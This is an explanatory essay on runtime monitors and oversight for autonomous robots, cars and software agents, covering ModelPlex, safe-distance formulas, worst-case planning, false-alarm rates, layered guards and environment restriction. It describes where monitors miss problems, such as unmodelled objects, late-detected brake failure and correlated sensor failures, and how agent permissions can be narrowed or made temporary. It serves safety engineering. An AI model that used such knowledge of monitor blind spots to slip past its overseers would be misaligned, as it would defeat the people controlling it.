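ModelPlex, a method developed by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, tests whether the model still fits the world. It works in three steps:

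1. Before deployment, engineers prove that the model is safe.
2. ModelPlex derives from the model a formula that relates each set of measurements to the next, with a proof that the formula is correct.
3. During operation, a monitor puts the measurements into the formula. If the formula is true, the model could have produced the observed change. If it is false, a fallback such as braking takes over.

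*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a study of a safety model for self-driving cars, states that when the check succeeds, the safety proof also applies to the new state.

For the bouncing ball, let x be its height and v its speed at one measurement, and x⁺ and v⁺ the same quantities at the next. The main part of the formula is:

2g(x⁺ − x) = v² − (v⁺)²

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. Suppose the ball falls from rest at 1 metre and the second measurement comes just after the bounce. The left side is −19.6, so the ball should leave the ground at 4.4 metres per second. A real ball loses energy in the bounce and might leave at 3.7 metres per second, which makes the right side −13.7. The monitor trips because Platzer's model assumes the bounce loses no energy. It has detected that the model is wrong, but a soft floor or a faulty speed sensor could have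 produced the same result.

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, applied the method to a wheeled robot. When all obstacles are stationary, their robot may accelerate only if its distance from the nearest one is more than:

v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

In this formula, v is the robot's speed, b its braking power, A its maximum acceleration and ε its longest reaction time. The first term is the distance the robot needs to stop. The rest covers the case where it accelerates for the whole reaction time before braking. At 1 metre per second, with A and b both at 1 metre per second squared and a reaction time of 0.05 seconds, the robot needs 0.60 metres. If obstacles can also move at 1 metre per second, a longer version of the formula gives 1.70 metres.

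Mitsch and colleagues proved a version of this for any number of obstacles. An obstacle in their model is just a point that moves no faster than some maximum speed, so the robot doesn't need a category for it. Suppose robot 2 in the warehouse gets a laser scanner and a monitor based on this model. The results would be:

| What the overseer does not know about | What the monitor does |
|---|---|
| The fourth robot, in view of the scanner | Blocks unsafe acceleration near it, as near any obstacle |
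| The fourth robot, out of reach of every sensor | Nothing |
| A forklift that can exceed the maximum speed in the model | Trips once the scanner measures the excess speed |
| Oil that halves the power of the brakes | Trips only after the robot brakes |
| A battery that slowly overheats | Nothing, while the robot moves normally |

The alarm about the oil may come too late. At 1 metre per second the robot normally stops in 0.5 metres, so it may start braking only slightly farther than that from a shelf. On the oil it needs 1 metre to stop. Half a second after it starts braking, its speed is 0.75 metres per second instead of the expected 0.5. This trips the monitor, but the fallback is to brake, which the robot is already doing.

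Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, prove two theorems about when a monitor can keep a robot safe. The first covers bad decisions by the controller, which the monitor can replace before they reach the motors. The second covers departures of the physical world from the model, and it guarantees safety only if the fallback takes over as the departure begins, which is before the sensors show it. Unlike ordinary software, which can often stop after an error and try again, a moving robot cannot go back, so designers monitor for early signs of a collision, such as too little room to stop.

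A monitor also covers only the individuals that its formula mentions. One of Mitsch and Platzer's examples has two aircraft, one of which flies in a straight line. If that aircraft turned, its measured positions would contradict the model, but the monitor would not react to a third aircraft approaching, because none of its variables describes one.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest building perception systems that use their world model to predict the sensor data and correct the model when the prediction fails. Most perception systems instead work from images to objects and give the latest sensor data priority over what the model has accumulated. In Bloomfield and Rushby's design, a pedestrian's sudden disappearance would be a prediction error that needs an explanation, whereas the Cruise robotaxi lost track of the woman it later hit.

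### Whether anyone can prove safety in an open world

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, argues that nobody can. A controller can be cautious about an unfamiliar object only if the perception system reports high uncertainty. That requires the system to represent familiar and unfamiliar things differently, and no method guarantees that it will. The network whose features for dogs and cats overlapped is an example. Dietterich sees a similar problem in predicting behaviour. For instance, companies keep selling new kinds of personal transport, whose riders move in widely varying ways.

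Defenders of formal proofs can accept this and still make narrower claims. Mitsch and colleagues prove only that their robot will not hit anything while it is moving, provided that obstacles stay below a stated speed and the sensors and brakes work within stated limits. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them.

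This is a good defence of the method, but it does not justify calling the result an unqualified guarantee. People can challenge a stated assumption, such as a maximum speed for forklifts, more easily than the omission of a variable nobody thought to include, such as battery temperature. Dietterich has suggested describing such results as provable safety given certain assumptions, and measuring progress by how far researchers can reduce those assumptions.

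A stronger reply is that a model can account for some things without describing them. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this for people and other complex systems. The model specifies a set of things a person might do, rather than predicting what they will do, and the verifier checks that the plan is safe for every one of them.

Mitsch and colleagues treat slippery ground this way. Their model lets the motors and brakes deliver any fraction of the commanded power down to some minimum. If the minimum is one half, the robot in the earlier example must stay 1.15 metres from a stationary obstacle instead of 0.60. It can then stop in time on the oil, although its model includes neither oil nor a probability that the floor is slippery.

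This protection means the robot needs almost twice as much room, even on a dry floor. It also makes the monitor less sensitive. The model now allows for half-strength braking, so the oil no longer triggers the alarm. If the brakes work at only a quarter of their strength, the robot needs 2 metres to stop and the proof no longer applies.

If the set is too wide, the robot can do nothing. Mitsch and colleagues calculated the fastest safe speed through a doorway with 0.25 metres of clearance. For a robot with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and obstacles that could move at 2 metres per second, that speed was zero. The problem would be far worse for an overseer of a chatbot, because a set that contained everything a reader might do with an answer would rule out nearly every answer.

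### Planning for the worst case

Economists call uncertainty without known probabilities Knightian, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. One way to act under it is to consider a set C of probability distributions and choose the action with the best worst case:

max over a of [ min over p in C of E_p(U(a)) ]

Here U(a) is the value of what happens after action a, and E_p is its average under the distribution p.

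Suppose the short route through aisle 9 takes 10 seconds and the long way round takes 30, and a collision is as bad as a delay of 1,000 seconds. An ordinary Bayesian overseer that gives a collision in aisle 9 a probability of 1% expects the short route to take the equivalent of 10 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 20 seconds, so it takes that route. An overseer that knows only that the probability is between 0 and 5% plans for the worst case, 5%. The short route then takes the equivalent of 60 seconds, so the overseer goes the long way round without needing to know what might be in the aisle.

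Infra-Bayesianism, developed mainly by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, extends this rule to agents that learn. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis assigns a probability to everything the agent might observe, whereas an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of distributions, which can specify some probabilities and leave others open. For example, one hypothesis might be that robots keep to their commanded speed everywhere except aisle 7, where anything could happen. The agent can learn from the other aisles and plan for the worst in aisle 7.

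A hypothesis of this kind can be true without being complete, which removes one cause of misspecification. The true environment must still belong to at least one of the sets. If every hypothesis implies that aisle 9 is clear, planning for the worst case does not protect a robot from an unregistered robot parked there. If a hypothesis allows anything to happen anywhere, every action may have the same worst case, and the rule gives no reason to choose between them. The measure of value must also include the harm in question, because an overseer that counts only delays and collisions will not plan for a battery fire.

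### Responses that do not require a diagnosis

When an alarm does not identify what is wrong, the overseer cannot steer around the problem or repair its model, but it can still take actions that are useful whatever the cause, such as slowing down. If the robot in the earlier example halves its speed to 0.5 metres per second, the distance it needs from a stationary obstacle falls from 0.60 metres to 0.18 metres.

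For a software agent, the equivalent is to narrow its permissions. An overseer that notices something unexplained can withdraw the agent's permission to delete files or make payments but still let it read and draft. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest making some permissions temporary from the start. The system would operate for a fixed period, then shut down or enter a safe mode unless the verifier approved it again. This limits how long an undetected error can continue.

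The overseer can also ask a person, who may recognise a spill at a glance. This works only if the system can wait safely for an answer. The Cruise robotaxi, for example, was already pulling over when remote staff connected to it.

Stopping the system, the most obvious response, can be dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody can safely switch off the controller of a moving car. They recommend a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state while meeting fewer requirements and relying on weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

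Mitsch and colleagues show why even a controlled stop may not be enough. A robot meets their standard of "passive safety" if it is never moving when a collision happens. It could meet this standard by stopping directly in front of a forklift that has no time to brake. They therefore define "passive friendly safety", which also requires the robot to leave others enough room to stop. For an obstacle with speed V, braking power b_o and reaction time τ, that room is:

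V²/(2b_o) + τV

A forklift that travels at 2 metres per second, brakes at 1 metre per second squared and takes one second to react needs 4 metres to stop. To leave other vehicles enough room when it stops, the robot needs information about how well they can brake. If the alarm concerns an unidentified vehicle, the robot may not have this information. Designers can reduce the problem by choosing stopping places in advance, such as marked bays outside the forklift lanes, although the robot still has to reach one.

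### Why most alarms will be false

The right response also depends on how often the alarm is correct. Suppose one check in 10,000 involves something missing from the model. The detector catches 90% of these cases and has a false alarm rate of 1%. In a million checks:

- 100 cases involve something missing, and the detector flags 90 of them.
- 999,900 cases do not, and the detector flags 9,999 of them.

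Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are real, or about 0.9%. The detector is still useful, because an alarm raises the probability that something is missing from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 112, while the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 1 in 99,000. But a person who investigates every alarm will find nothing missing more than 99% of the time, and may stop taking the alarms seriously.

These figures favour a quick first response. If the robot loses ten seconds slowing down for each alarm, the warehouse loses about 19 minutes for every real case it catches. If a person spends five minutes on each alarm, catching one real case takes more than nine hours. Immediate braking can still be worth it when the possible harm is severe, since a 1 in 112 chance of hitting someone is very high. Uber's designers did the opposite by adding the one-second pause before emergency braking.

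A second detector could screen alarms before they reach a person. If it has the same accuracy as the first and its errors are independent, it will confirm 81 of the 90 real alarms and about 100 of the 9,999 false ones. The person then has about 181 alarms to investigate instead of 10,089, and about 45% of them are real. But 19 real cases never reach a person, up from 10 with one detector.

The assumed rate of one in 10,000 matters as much as the detector's quality. If the rate were one in 1,000, about 8% of the first detector's alarms would be real. Operators seldom know this rate, because undetected cases do not appear in any log.

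### Independent sensors and monitors

A guard with its own sensor can catch things that are missing from the main model. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is automatic emergency braking, which uses a simple sensor such as radar and a simple model of how the car moves. It can brake for a pedestrian the main perception system has missed, without first classifying the pedestrian. US rules as of 2024 require it on new cars and light trucks by September 2029.

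Because such a guard has so little information, it may brake hard for something harmless and cause a rear-end collision. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest adding a middle layer with a different learned model. Suppose the main system identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and plans to drive over it. The guard would brake hard at the last moment, but the middle layer could treat the box as an unclassified, possibly dangerous obstruction and have the car change lanes early. Each extra layer adds cost, and engineers have to design the layers together so that their disagreements don't keep stopping the car.

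The benefit of adding layers of oversight depends on how independent the layers are. If two detectors each miss 10% of obstacles and their failures are unrelated, both will miss the same obstacle only 1% of the time. If smoke blinds both to the same 5% of obstacles, at least 5% will go undetected, however good the detectors are otherwise. Bloomfield and Rushby write that systems with diverse components are generally more reliable, but that it is difficult to show how much diversity helps in a particular case. Shared failures also make capture–recapture estimates of what both detectors missed unreliable.

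### Inventories from another source

Sometimes the missing information is already in someone else's records. The warehouse's security gate might log every machine that enters or leaves. If the log shows four robots inside and the overseer's model lists three, the overseer can tell that one is missing from its model. This would work even if the fourth robot were switched off in a dead end, where none of the overseer's sensors could detect it.

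The comparison resembles the fact-by-fact checks that helped language models find omissions in clinical notes, and it has the same limits. The gate log has to be independent of the overseer's register, and someone has to keep it accurate. The log would show only that a robot had entered, so the overseer would still have to search for it. Because the log covers only machines, detecting the oil would require another source, such as a record of leaks or a regular floor inspection. An inspection cannot reveal a leak that starts after it.

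### Making the environment match the model

Designers can restrict the environment instead of improving the model. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, gives the example of steam locomotives. Although they are complicated machines, they almost never leave their rails, so engineers assessing their safety don't have to consider what a locomotive would do on a street, field or beach.

The warehouse could install a gate that opens only for registered robots. The closed-world assumption about robots would then be reasonable, as it is for an airline's timetable, because the owner of the list also controls what exists. The contractor's robot would have to wait outside until someone registered it. The warehouse could also ban machines that contain oil, but it might have to pay for different equipment.

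Bloomfield and Rushby propose guards that each operate under narrow conditions, such as one that prevents forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph. Engineers can analyse such a guard much more thoroughly than one meant for all driving. A car would need several of these guards and a way to switch between them, which would probably require machine learning. The switch could fail to recognise that the car had left the highway, so the problem of detecting an unfamiliar situation would remain, in a simpler form.

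Someone also has to check that the restrictions still hold. Zou points out that learned world models usually do not represent the assumptions and operating limits on which a safety argument depends. A car's model might predict traffic in fog very well but not represent that engineers approved the car only for clear weather. Designers have to add such limits explicitly and give the overseer a way to check whether they are met, such as a visibility sensor.

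Restrictions work best when a system acts in an environment its owner controls. Worden argues that the consequences of AI systems often depend on people, so a guard's world model has to represent the social world as well as the physical one. A chatbot's owner can limit its tools and the subjects it discusses, but not what people do after reading its advice.
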